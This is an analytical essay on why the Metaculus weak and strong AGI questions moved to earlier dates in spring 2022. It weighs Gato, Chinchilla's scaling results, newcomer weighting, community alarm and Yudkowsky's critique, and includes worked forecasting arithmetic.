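### The forecaster who moved to 2026

In a forum discussion of Gato, one forecaster on the weak question explained that their main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to do "wordy things" and game playing in a single system. It had seemed plausible that researchers would never find that combination exciting. In that case, the four abilities could exist in separate programs for years before one system had them all, and the question would stay open long after AI had gone well past the level of each test.

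Gato did exactly this combination, so the doubt mostly went away. The forecaster had predicted 2034 when the community median was 2042, and changed the prediction to 2026 in response to the news of Gato.

An invented example shows how such a change can shift a date by years. Suppose that all the abilities exist in separate systems at the start of 2030. With chance p, somebody combines them at once. Otherwise the combination comes after a delay that is equally likely to be any length up to 20 years. The chance that the combined system exists t years after the start of 2030 is

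p + (1 − p) × t/20

and the median is the point at which this reaches one half. If p is below one half, that happens after

t = 20 × (0.5 − p)/(1 − p)

years. If p is one half or more, the median is 2030 itself.

| Chance p of combining at once | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | mid-2037 | late 2043 |
| 0.35 | mid-2034 | spring 2042 |
| 0.5 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 0.8 | 2030 | 2030 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 brings the median forward by seven and a half years, although the forecaster does not expect any single ability sooner. The effect is uneven, and going from 0.2 to 0.35 is enough to move the median about three years, roughly as far as the weak question's median moved between late April and mid-June. So the pool's move around Gato did not require most forecasters to reason as this one did, or any of them to be sure that a laboratory would complete the work.

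The forecaster's numbers fit the same pattern. If the separate abilities were due in 2026, a median of 2034 corresponds to a p of about one in six, and a median of 2026 to a p of at least one half. Removing a delay could bring the forecast to 2026 only if the forecaster already expected, before Gato, that everything else would be ready by then, including the adversarial Turing test, which was a bold view in May 2022.

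The forecaster also said they had deferred somewhat to the community, whose median had already fallen to early 2032 by the time DeepMind announced Gato. Some of the eight-year change may therefore be a delayed response to the April fall. Still, an existing member changed a forecast for a stated reason tied to a condition in the criteria, which is how a sound update on this question should work, even if its size is open to dispute.

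### The objection that Gato only joined known parts

Many machine learning researchers were unimpressed by Gato, and one explained why at length in the same forum. To train Gato, DeepMind first needed agents that could already do the control tasks. Gato then copied them, usually a little less well. Anyone who wanted a new skill could train the closest existing agent further, without building Gato. The mixture of tasks did not seem to help either. The critic argued that adding text and pictures to the training data made Gato look more general, but that its control results were better without them. The critic compared Gato to a shared folder of good specialised models, with the prompt merely selecting which one to use.

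Other participants replied that the recordings can also come from people, or from a program that is no longer available. That is true, and it makes imitation more useful than the critic allowed, but it does not rebut the main objection that Gato was no better than its parts.

The critic's complaint that Gato merely joined known parts is serious for a researcher choosing a method. It matters much less for the weak question, because the criteria set a level on each test and do not require that training on one help with another. If joining known parts is easy, a forecaster who expects the parts to arrive has less reason to add years for joining them, so the complaint is close to an argument for an earlier date. One forum user who shared the Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent*, concluded that if researchers can build specialised agents for hundreds or thousands of tasks, putting them into one model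 is now fairly simple.

The complaint about weak results has a similar answer. Gato was deliberately small, and it scored more than half as well as the expert on three quarters of its tasks, so "weak at most tasks" is an overstatement. Its poor conversation would matter if anyone had claimed that Gato itself met the criteria, but the forecaster claimed only that laboratories were now interested in the combination.

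Two parts of the objection still hold, however. First, the unified-system clause describes a system that can talk about the game while playing it or explain an answer it has just given. Captioning pictures and pressing buttons as separate tasks does not meet that description, even if one set of weights does both, and it is doubtful that Gato's dialogue was good enough to meet it. Second, DeepMind did not show that one network could combine language skill like PaLM's with skill at games without losing some of either.

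The other concerns the two tests that limit what a system may learn from. Gato's training method needs an expert to copy. It works as the forum post supposed for WinoGrande or conversation, where people have written more examples than any network can use. For Montezuma's Revenge, the system must learn from less than 100 hours of play, and the criteria do not say whether a network may imitate recordings from a teacher that practised for much longer. If it may, a laboratory could train on 90 hours of recordings of an expert's best games, and the test becomes fairly easy. If the teacher's practice counts as well, somebody first has to build a program that explores the whole pyramid in about half the time that Go-Explore needed, and joining that program to a language model would not get it built any sooner.

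## What the new models meant for the strong question's tests

The strong question has four different, harder tests, with no video game or SAT paper. A forecaster who moved its date in spring 2022 therefore needed different reasons from those that applied to the weak question. Whether the new models provided any depends on what the question required at the time, and its wording has since changed.

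### Which wording forecasters saw

Two of the tests use benchmarks published after the strong question opened in August 2020. MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, came out in September 2020, and APPS, a collection of programming problems, came out in May 2021. A third test names a model car from "circa-2021". So somebody rewrote the tests in May 2021 or later, and the later copies do not preserve the original wording.

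The rewritten tests were in place by about the middle of 2022, when a forum post comparing definitions of AGI copied them almost word for word. Its author mentioned Gato, which DeepMind announced on 12 May, and a commenter wrote of the two years since GPT-3. For April the evidence is thinner. Someone drafting the test that month would have had little reason to choose a 2021 model car, though, so April's forecasters probably saw the same text. It required a single system to:

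- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and everyone can exchange text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, with suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people;
- answer at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly in every MMLU subject, and 90 per cent on average across subjects;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

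Metaculus describes the strong question's tests as tasks that at least some people can complete. That is a much higher bar than the weak question's, which is based on a typical college-educated person. One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car task. The strong question has the same unified-system clause as the weak question and can be settled in the same ways.

Matthew Barnett, a Metaculus member, wrote the strong question. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay from May 2022, credits him with proposing solutions to "major ambiguities" in Metaculus's AGI question that could have prevented it from ever resolving. The essay does not say which of the two questions it means, or what he proposed. He later wrote a separate question about the Turing test alone and called the older definition out of date, so the gaps he saw in that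 test are clearer.

The separate question requires judges and human participants who are experts on AI and its usual failures. It also defines a pass, which the strong question leaves to Metaculus's administrators. At least half the judges must rate the system as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, a system would pass if half the judges guessed that one of the people was the machine, even if the other half guessed correctly. The strong question's Turing test still has its old wording.

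The MMLU test was harder to pass in 2022 than it is now. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from 26 February 2026, lists only the 90 per cent average and no longer includes a minimum for each subject.

### How far away each test was

| Test | Required | Closest result by the end of May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | two hours, with text, images and audio | no public system conversed in all three |
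| Model car | full assembly from instructions | a chair frame, with the order of steps programmed by hand |
| MMLU | 90% average, 75% in every subject | about 69% average (PaLM) |
| APPS, interview level | 90% on the first answer | just under 10%, with five answers allowed |

The spring's results were closest to the requirement on MMLU. The test covers 57 subjects, including astronomy, clinical knowledge and high school chemistry, with at least 100 multiple-choice questions in each. Guessing gets a quarter of them right. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports a score of 34.5 per cent for people without special training, recruited online, and estimates that experts would get about 89.8 per cent. The estimate uses the 95th percentile of human test-takers, with educated guesses where no such figure existed. The strong question's 90 per cent requirement is therefore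 slightly above the estimated score with a different expert answering each subject, and it is doubtful that any one person could reach it.

The minimum of 75 per cent in every subject made the test harder still. A system could average 90 per cent overall but have a true accuracy of 80 per cent in ten subjects with 100 questions each. It would then have about a 9 per cent chance of scoring below 75 per cent in any one of those subjects through bad luck, and about a 60 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of the ten.

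Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent in March and PaLM about 69 per cent in April. Chinchilla scored more than 90 per cent in four subjects: sociology, international law, US foreign policy, and high school government and politics. Its average across the other 53 was therefore at most 66 per cent, well below the minimum.

The APPS test was much further from being passed. A program solves a problem only if it gives the right output on every test case, with no partial credit. DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, solved just under 10 per cent of the interview-level problems. It wrote tens of thousands of programs for each problem, filtered them and submitted five, while the strong question allows only one submission. Neither Chinchilla's developers nor PaLM's reported a score on APPS.

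The model car test was probably the furthest from being passed. In 2018, researchers in Singapore used two industrial robot arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but they had programmed the order of the steps themselves. In early April 2022, Google introduced SayCan, in which a language model turned a written request into a series of skills that a robot already had, such as finding a drink can and picking it up. In May, Gato used a real robot arm to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes and succeeded about half the time. Assembling a kit with many small parts takes far more dexterity than picking up a can or stacking blocks, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the build.

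### What Chinchilla found

Anyone who trains a language model has a limited amount of computation and can spend it on a larger network or on more text. For a network with N parameters trained on D tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is about

C ≈ 6ND

so with a fixed budget, doubling the size means halving the text. Laboratories had mostly spent extra computation on size. The largest language models before Chinchilla had up to 530 billion parameters, and most had seen only about 300 billion tokens.

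Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best way to divide computation between network size (N) and training text (D). In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of computation, varied the network's size, and recorded its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Intermediate sizes did best, since very small networks did poorly and very large ones were trained on too little text for their size. Two other methods gave nearly the same answer. Both N and D should grow roughly with the square root of the computation, so with ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. An influential analysis from 2020 had recommended 5.5 times the size and only 1.8 times the text.

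The researchers traced part of the disagreement to how the earlier group trained its models. That group used a training schedule of the same length for every model and treated results from partway through as the results of shorter runs. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules of their own.

One of the three methods fits a formula to the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The next term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the last is the extra loss from limited training text. The fitted values were about 1.69 for E, 406 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. With these values, the formula shows what was wrong with Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model.

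| | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Most of Gopher's extra loss came from training on too little text. According to the formula, even a network of unlimited size would have an extra loss of 0.251 after training on 300 billion tokens, slightly more than Chinchilla's 0.247. Laboratories that kept making models larger without training them on more text were close to the limit of that approach.

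Textbooks still teach the result as a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a network of N parameters takes 120N² operations, so Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations would be enough to train one with about 69 billion parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also takes less compute to run, because it is a quarter of Gopher's size.

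Some of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher may have come from its different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or its slightly different mix of text. The researchers also had only two large models to compare. But Chinchilla did better on nearly everything they measured, and small differences in training are unlikely to explain all of that.

### Nearing a test and speeding up

A new result can bring a forecast date closer by showing that a system is nearer to passing a test than the forecaster thought, or by leading the forecaster to expect faster progress on what remains.

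Suppose a forecaster expects to wait R years at the current pace. If a result amounts to d years of unexpected progress, the wait falls to R − d. If it convinces them that progress will be k times as fast as they had assumed, the wait falls to R/k. Before the April announcements, the strong question's median was about 35 years away. Two years of unexpected progress would have reduced that to 33 years, but a pace one and a half times as fast would have reduced it to about 23, where the median stood on 20 April.

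Chinchilla's MMLU score gives a rough value for d. In a 2021 forecasting exercise, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure 15 months early. At the rate implied by the two forecasts, 6.3 points a year, the best score would have reached Chinchilla's 67.6 per cent in about February 2024, so Chinchilla was nearly two years ahead of the forecast. PaLM's additional point or two would add a few months to that lead.

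Those two years matter only to a forecaster who expects MMLU to be the last test that an AI passes. Someone who expects the model car to take until 2050 and MMLU until 2035 should not change the strong question's date when their MMLU estimate moves to 2033. Through its effect on MMLU forecasts, Chinchilla can therefore account for about two of the twelve years by which the median fell in April, and probably fewer for most forecasters.

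Chinchilla is much better evidence about the speed of progress. The 2021 forecasters had underestimated how quickly scores would rise, and Gopher had beaten their June 2022 figure before Chinchilla did. The formula also gives a reason to expect faster progress from then on. Starting from Gopher, a laboratory that followed the 2020 advice would have removed about 7 per cent of the extra loss with each doubling of computation. Starting from Chinchilla and splitting the increase evenly between model size and training data, it would remove about 10 per cent.

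That figure is close to the one and a half times that would explain April's move, but loss is not the same as progress on the tests, so the match does not confirm that explanation. It does show that it was reasonable in April 2022 to believe language models had sped up by about this much.

A sceptic had two good replies. Laboratories could correct the imbalance only once, so much of the jump from Gopher to Chinchilla was a one-time gain. The new recipe also required enormous amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Chinchilla. Someone who doubted that laboratories could find that much good text could have read the paper as a warning of a slowdown.

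Chinchilla gave little direct reason to expect a system to pass the strong question's car test sooner. Its developers expected the balance between network size and data to matter for other kinds of data too, but they found that networks need far more data than people had thought. Written text is plentiful, while recordings of robots doing delicate assembly are scarce and expensive to make. A forecaster could still move the date for the car test earlier if they believed that general language ability would help with planning the assembly, an idea that SayCan and Gato gave some support, or that better AI would speed up research on robots.

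Chinchilla can explain a large shift on the strong question only for forecasters who came to expect faster progress in language and thought it would carry over to robots. It did not bring the question's four tests near enough to explain such a shift.

### Did the strong question follow the weak one?

The opposing reading is that most forecasters on the strong question never went through its tests, but saw the weak question's date fall and moved the strong one to match because the two titles differ by a word. This can be reasonable. Both questions include a Turing test and require a unified system, so evidence about one is partly evidence about the other. But a forecaster who reasons only this way adds no new information about the model car or programming tests.

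The medians help somewhat to tell the readings apart. Someone who expects the strong system a fixed number of years after the weak one will move both dates by the same number of years, while someone who believes all progress has sped up will shorten both waits by the same proportion, and so move the later date by more years.

| | Wait until the weak median | Wait until the strong median |
|---|---|---|
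| Start of April 2022 | 20.5 years | 35 years |
| 20 April | 9.8 years | 23 years |
| June | 6.6 years | 16 years |

In April, the weak and strong questions' dates moved earlier by almost the same number of years, as the fixed-gap account predicts. Between 20 April and June, the strong question's date moved more than twice as far as the weak question's, which does not fit that account unless Gato, which could control a robot arm, narrowed the gap in May. The wait until each date shrank by about a third over the same period, as a general speed-up would suggest. A general speed-up fits April less well, because the weak question's wait halved while the strong question's fell by only a third, but PaLM had also brought some of the weak question's tests nearer, which would explain the difference.

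The speed-up reading fits the dates slightly better, but the strong question's early figures are too rough to be conclusive. A forecaster who cut both waits by a third on a hunch would also produce the same pattern as one who had thought carefully about scaling.

Individual forecasters' histories would be better evidence. Someone who changed both forecasts within a few minutes was probably treating them as a pair, whereas someone who changed the strong one after reading about SayCan, and gave the robot test as the reason, was not. The forecaster who explained a move to 2026 on the weak question cited that question's own criteria. Similar explanations for the strong question would count heavily against the idea that its date merely followed the weak question's.

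Forecasts on single tests would also help explain the shift. If predictions for robot assembly had not moved in April while the strong question's date fell by twelve years, its forecasters either expected the robot test to be passed early or were not thinking about it. If predictions for assembly and programming had also moved, a belief in faster progress would be the more likely cause. Forum users have disagreed about how many Metaculus members work from the criteria. One thought that most were used to checking how a question's wording differs from its title, while others suspected that many forecast their own idea of AGI. Another complained that Metaculus medians on related questions are often inconsistent, which suggests that members don't carefully keep their forecasts consistent.

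Any such check should also separate forecasters who changed their minds from those who had just joined. A commenter under Leong's post suggested doing this for the weak question. It was at least as necessary for the strong question, where about 15 new forecasts moved the median substantially in June.

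## The view that the drop came from new forecasters and shared alarm

Leong posted about the falling date on 12 April 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which counts AI risk among its main causes. About seven hours later, a commenter, Basil Halperin, pointed out two ways the median could have fallen. People already forecasting on the weak question might have moved their dates earlier, or people who had expected AGI soon all along might have entered a forecast for the first time, without anyone changing their mind. Halperin thought both would be equally informative in a real-money market, but suspected that on a forecasting site the second might be a mere composition effect.

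He did not explain why a market would be different, but the likely reason is that existing traders can profit by correcting a price that newcomers push too far. A Metaculus member who thinks the newcomers are wrong gains almost nothing by returning to forecast again, and the member's old forecast loses weight in the meantime. The pooled forecast can therefore move a long way just because the people who would object are busy that week.

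### Seventy more forecasters in a month

Halperin returned that afternoon with what he called a crude measure. The number of people who had forecast on the weak question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, about a quarter. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, put the number who had joined "over the last few days" at 60. Both figures fit the count of 298 in the comment from early April, which implies that about 14 people joined in the first weeks of Halperin's month and about 56 in the days just before 12 April.

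These people were new to the question but not necessarily to Metaculus. Some may have been forecasting on the site for years and skipped a question that wouldn't reward them for a long time. The count also stays the same when someone already counted revises a forecast, so it doesn't show how many of the original 284 did so.

By the time the count stood at 298, the median had already moved from 2043 to 2039. Almost 18 new forecasts had arrived within the week, but only about 14 people had joined since the middle of March. If both rough counts are right, at least a few of that week's forecasts came from members revising earlier ones.

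### What sixty newcomers could do to the median

Under Metaculus's square-root weighting, the total weight of the oldest m forecasts is close to

2(√m − 1)e^√m

Suppose that the 60 newcomers made the 60 most recent forecasts. The share of the weight left to the other 294 members is

(√294 − 1)e^√294 / ((√354 − 1)e^√354) ≈ 0.17

so the newcomers, who were 17 per cent of the forecasters, held 83 per cent of the weight.

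With that much weight, the newcomers did not need extreme views to move the date. If the older members gave a 35 per cent chance of weakly general AI by 2036, an invented figure that is plausible for a pool with a median in the early 2040s, the newcomers would need to give a 53 per cent chance to bring the pooled chance to 50 per cent and the median to 2036. Their own median would be only slightly earlier than the one Leong reported.

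The way Metaculus combines date forecasts makes little difference here. If the site took a weighted median of members' individual dates instead of averaging their curves, the newcomers would still determine the result. Even if every existing member had a later date than every newcomer, the pooled median would fall at the 60th percentile of the newcomers' medians.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that no existing member forecast in those same few days. A returning member's revision also enters at the top of the ranking and reduces the newcomers' weight. The table shows what happens if some existing members came back at the same time and the two groups arrived evenly mixed. The last column gives the chance by 2036 that the newcomers would have needed to state if the returning members had resubmitted their old forecasts and nobody else had changed theirs.

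| Existing members who also forecast | Newcomers' weight | Returning members' weight | Everyone else's weight | Chance by 2036 needed from newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 53% |
| 30 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 59% |
| 60 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 66% |
| 120 | 33% | 67% | under 1% | 80% |

If 60 members returned, the newcomers would have had to be about twice as confident as the old pool to move the median to 2036 on their own. If 120 returned, the newcomers would have had to be nearly certain of something the old pool thought unlikely. It is doubtful that 120 of the 284 members came back within a few days to a question many had probably forgotten, but 30 could easily have done so, given how widely people were discussing the papers.

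The same arithmetic applies to the first part of the fall, from 2043 to 2039. Fourteen newcomers among 298 forecasters could hold at most 35 per cent of the weight. If the old pool's probability rose evenly from 35 per cent by 2036 to 50 per cent by 2043, it was about 41 per cent by 2039, and the 14 would have had to give about 66 per cent to bring the date to 2039. A handful of worried people could have done so, but all 14 would also have to have made the most recent forecasts, which is unlikely given the week's count of almost 18. Newcomers could fairly easily have caused the later fall from 2039 to 2036, but existing members probably had a larger part in the fall from 2043 to 2039.

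### The alarm on LessWrong

AllAmericanBreakfast suggested that the influx came from hype from the papers and panic on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI. The commenter did not know whether the new forecasts were a thoughtful response to the results or "panic and following the crowd". The question was about the distant future, carried no financial incentive, and touched on a subject where people signal group membership. In the same comment, AllAmericanBreakfast also blamed a signal boost from Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, but his newsletter about the drop came out six days later, so it can only have affected what happened after that.

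Alexander had the same worry in that newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. He observed that many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong. A debate there between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about how suddenly AI would become powerful had already moved a related Metaculus question by a few per cent. Yudkowsky had since published his "Death with Dignity" essay, in which he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. Alexander thought the essay made no new argument about dates but had affected people much more strongly than earlier warnings because of its emotional framing. He counted himself among the "kind of panicky" and worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt the beliefs of those around them instead of relying on their own evidence. He said he did not know whether such panic moves forecasting tournaments.

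The influence he could point to was a few per cent, far less than the 22 points by which the pool's probability of AGI by October 2042 seems to have risen in April. But the earlier episode was a debate between two people who disagreed, whereas in April the loudest voice was on one side.

A LessWrong post from that week, now titled *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), cited PaLM and other papers from the previous week and put the chance above 30 per cent that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. "Short timelines" means a belief that very powerful AI is close. The post called on the leaders of effective altruism to turn to mass advocacy among AI experts. By 10 April its writer had withdrawn the call, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and as an expression of exasperation, but still stood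 by the probabilities. The popular economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted both the post and the retraction in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*

Someone who shared that writer's probabilities could easily have given a 53 per cent chance by 2036 on the weak question. So the week's alarm was strong enough to produce the kind of newcomer that the arithmetic requires, although dangerous AI is not the same as a system that passes the four tests.

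A reply under the post shows how such a newcomer could move the pool without having learned anything new. Over fifteen years, the writer's estimate of when AGI would arrive had gone from 60–90 years away to 40–60 after the Go program AlphaGo, then 15–30 after the language model GPT-2, and finally to an 80 per cent chance of arrival in 2–15 years. The latest papers had not surprised the writer and had only reinforced an existing view. The reply doesn't mention a Metaculus account, but if the writer had entered a first forecast that week, the median would have moved earlier because of beliefs formed over the previous couple of years.

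### Was it a cascade?

Alexander suspected that something other than evidence caused the drop, mainly because the April models did not seem to him more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, though he added that he was no expert. He could think of four or five equally exciting results in the past decade, and found it odd that forecasters had halved the remaining wait in response to these. The implied argument is a good one. If results like these come along every two years or so, a forecaster should already expect the next one, and should not change the date when it arrives on schedule.

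However, the excitement around a result is a poor guide to its relevance to a question's tests. PaLM was relevant to the weak question's language tests, and Chinchilla to how fast language models would improve. The argument is much stronger for DALL-E 2, since none of the four tests involves generating images. Anyone who moved their date because of DALL-E 2 was responding to a general impression of progress.

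The timing may also have exaggerated that impression. One reply to the fire alarm post noted that laboratories tend to announce results in clusters before the major conferences, so three announcements in nine days did not necessarily mean that the field had sped up. The commenter could not find a conference deadline that matched the timing, but another pointed out that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, were about to open.

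The replies to the post do not look much like a cascade, in which people stop stating their private doubts. Here people stated them at length. One person who found the week's progress upsetting warned that the movement could lose its ability to think carefully if people raised an alarm. Another put the three-to-seven-year scenario at about 10 per cent. Several objected that there was no plan, and their objections led to the retraction. On 9 April another member posted an offer to bet against people with short timelines. However, the doubters had less reason than the alarmed to enter a forecast, so the argument on the forum could have been fairly balanced while the new forecasts were not.

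Some forecasters may also have copied the community forecast, which would have slowed the fall. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) explains that a Metaculus member can collect points by entering the community forecast on many questions. Copying makes the pool slower to adapt, because each copied forecast adds weight to the current figure. A newcomer who copied the weak question's median on 9 April would have helped to hold it where it was. To bring the date forward, new forecasters had to predict earlier dates than the pool did.

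Metaculus now sorts its questions by activity by default, so a question with many new forecasts or comments rises to the top of the homepage, where more people see it and forecast on it. If the site worked the same way in 2022, the first revisions would have attracted more. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forecaster admits to updating when a question reaches the front page, usually in the direction of the crowd. Members who update this way would have kept the date falling for days after the papers came out, even without panic.

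Charles Dillon looked for herding in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, using 626 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. If later forecasters cluster around the median, the range covered by the middle half of forecasts should narrow as more people join. On the questions he followed, that range was 22 percentage points with 4 forecasters and 21 with 32. The median also kept moving, by 7 points on average between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd, and the direction of one move did not predict the direction of the next. He found little sign of herding, or at least none that grew with the number of forecasters.

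His result is somewhat reassuring about Metaculus in general, but less so about April 2022. He left out questions that ran for more than a year, and his method assumes that forecasters arrive steadily, whereas one set of news drew a sudden influx to the weak question. Forecasters can also share a bias they picked up elsewhere, even if none of them copies the displayed forecast.

### Telling newcomers from converts

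Metaculus could separate the two causes by recomputing the April median from its records in two ways. The first would exclude anyone who first forecast after the end of March, and the second would include these newcomers but keep everyone else at their March forecast. If the first median still fell to the mid-2030s, existing members had changed their minds. If only the second did, the newcomers were responsible. A mixture is more likely, and the gaps between the medians would show how much each cause contributed.

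No one seems to have published such a calculation. The closest work is a Metaculus Journal article by Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee, who removed one user at a time from each yes/no question, recomputed the community forecast and compared the accuracy. More than 90 per cent of these removals changed the forecast's Brier score by less than 2 per cent. But even on questions with over 100 forecasters, removing one person could change the score by 5 to 10 per cent, and Bosse described the recency-weighted median as sometimes "a bit jumpy". *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* similarly rebuilt the forecast from a few accomplished forecasters. Both studies cover only yes/no questions. For date questions, Dillon found that the public data lacked a complete history of the forecasts, so outsiders could not easily have run the test.

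Bosse also found that the average forecast improved the pool while the average user made it slightly worse. Both can be true if prolific members account for most of the improvement and people who forecast only a few times add noise. In that case, an influx of occasional forecasters deserves less trust than an equal number of revisions by regulars. These effects are small and describe a tendency across many questions.

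*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) starts from Halperin's concern that an aggregate can shift because different people are forecasting, so it follows named people who have given at least two dated forecasts. Most of them moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and to later dates in 2025. The Metaculus community also moved later in 2025, so in that year at least, the aggregate moved in the same direction as individuals who were changing their minds. The comparison groups everything from 2023 or before at a single date, so it can't show whether individuals changed their minds in the spring of 2022.

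*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined whether a newer shared influence, the biases of language models, had spread into Metaculus forecasts. Shifts in the community forecast correlated only weakly with the models' predictions (0.20), and the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for both people and models moving toward the truth as evidence builds up. It is similarly hard to separate alarm from evidence in April 2022, because the forecasters who read the alarmed posts had also read the papers. Nobody can make the equivalent correction for the weak question until it resolves and the true date is known.

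The paper also argues that a recency-weighted median can stay stable despite a small number of influenced forecasters. That is true when they are spread out over time, but if 60 of the 354 forecasters arrive together, they can hold most of the weight.

### Why newcomers do not explain it all

A newcomer's forecast can carry as much information as a member's revision. Someone who reads the PaLM paper, concludes that AI will pass language tests sooner and goes to Metaculus to say so is using the site as intended. The older forecasts that newcomers displaced dated from before the papers, and in some cases probably from 2020 or 2021, so a pool made up mainly of people who had read the news may have been better informed. But the news probably attracted the people it impressed, since those who read the same paper and were unimpressed had little reason to visit the site.

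The median's later path is evidence against a short burst of panic. The April newcomers' share of the weight would have dropped from 83 per cent to about 15 after 60 newer forecasts by other people. If the later forecasts had come mostly from calmer members with dates in the 2040s, the median would have gone back up. It did not, and on 31 October it stood at 2028, according to Hadshar. The people who forecast from May onward therefore had early dates too. Some of them had Gato to consider, and others may have belonged to the same worried circle, so the lack of a rebound is stronger evidence against a passing scare than against a lasting change in who was forecasting.

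Some long-standing forecasters also said they had moved their dates. The clearest case is the forecaster who went from 2034 to 2026 after Gato, but that was in May, and one person cannot represent a pool of more than 350.

The best evidence comes from the companion question, which asked what date top forecasters would expect on 1 July 2022. The answer was June 2030, only about fifteen months later than the median for all forecasters on 3 July. If "top" means a strong record on resolved questions, few of them can have been newcomers brought in by the April alarm. If newcomers alone had caused the drop, the top forecasters' date should still have been near 2040.

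The 81 people who forecast on that companion question had expected the top forecasters to hold back more than they did. When it closed on 26 April, its median was May 2035 and its lower quartile was May 2031. The weak question itself was already at early 2032, so some of those forecasts may have been stale. Still, anyone who thought in late April that experienced forecasters would resist the excitement could have forecast that on the companion question, and the answer was earlier than its lower quartile.

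Top forecasters may also have followed the crowd, since they saw the same falling median and read some of the same posts, and the comparison lacks their dates from before April. But in July they were still within about fifteen months of the crowd, even though agreeing with it would earn them nothing until the question resolved, probably years later. Newcomers probably account for much of the speed of the fall in the second week of April, and for less of where the date ended up.

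## The view that forecasters should have moved earlier

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that anyone reasoning well about AI should have held an earlier AGI date long before April 2022, and so should have learned little from the spring's announcements. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes two public remarks in which he made this point. On 18 April, when the weak question's median had reached 2033, he wrote of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner would have taken six years before. He also wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of what the same forecast would be in three more years would be "saner".

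He made the second remark on 12 May, the day DeepMind announced Gato. He wrote that other people seemed to need strange inputs to reach conclusions they could have reached with none, and that they had waited for an "obvious whack on the head". Gato had not changed his own view. In a later comment summarizing both remarks, he said that the median had fallen five years on evidence that had not changed his view, and had fallen another five a month later.

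Yudkowsky's memory of the second fall fits the strong question better than the weak one. Between late April and mid-June, the weak question's median moved a net three years, while the strong question's moved about seven. Jotto999, the Metaculus member who wrote the essay, took the first remark to be about the weak question. But Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended him by pointing to a fall from 2052 to 2035, which matches only the strong question.

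Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI forecasting, made a more specific version of the complaint in the comments under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He wrote that Metaculus "really should have updated earlier" because Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. Kokotajlo thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he didn't claim a track record to prove it. He thought it reasonable for people who did not know the AI literature well to defer to Metaculus over himself or Yudkowsky.

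### Expected changes must cancel

Yudkowsky's complaint rests on a rule of probability known on LessWrong as conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, forecasters should not expect their own probability to rise on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to raise it today.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p. With chance q some piece of news will arrive and raise the probability to a, and otherwise it will fall to b. Then

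p = qa + (1 − q)b

because today's probability is the average of the probabilities the forecaster may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Take someone who gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and sees a 29 per cent chance (two in seven) of a breakthrough that would raise this to 55. Those cases contribute about 16 points to the 30. The other 14 have to come from the 71 per cent of cases without a breakthrough, so in those the forecaster must end up at about 20.

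A large jump therefore doesn't break the rule, as long as the forecaster has been moving the other way while nothing happened. The table shows the same forecaster over two years in which the breakthrough is equally likely to come at any moment if it hasn't already.

| Months without a breakthrough | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Jump if the breakthrough comes now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 25 points |
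| 6 | 28% | 27 points |
| 12 | 25% | 30 points |
| 18 | 23% | 32 points |
| 24 | 20% | 35 points |

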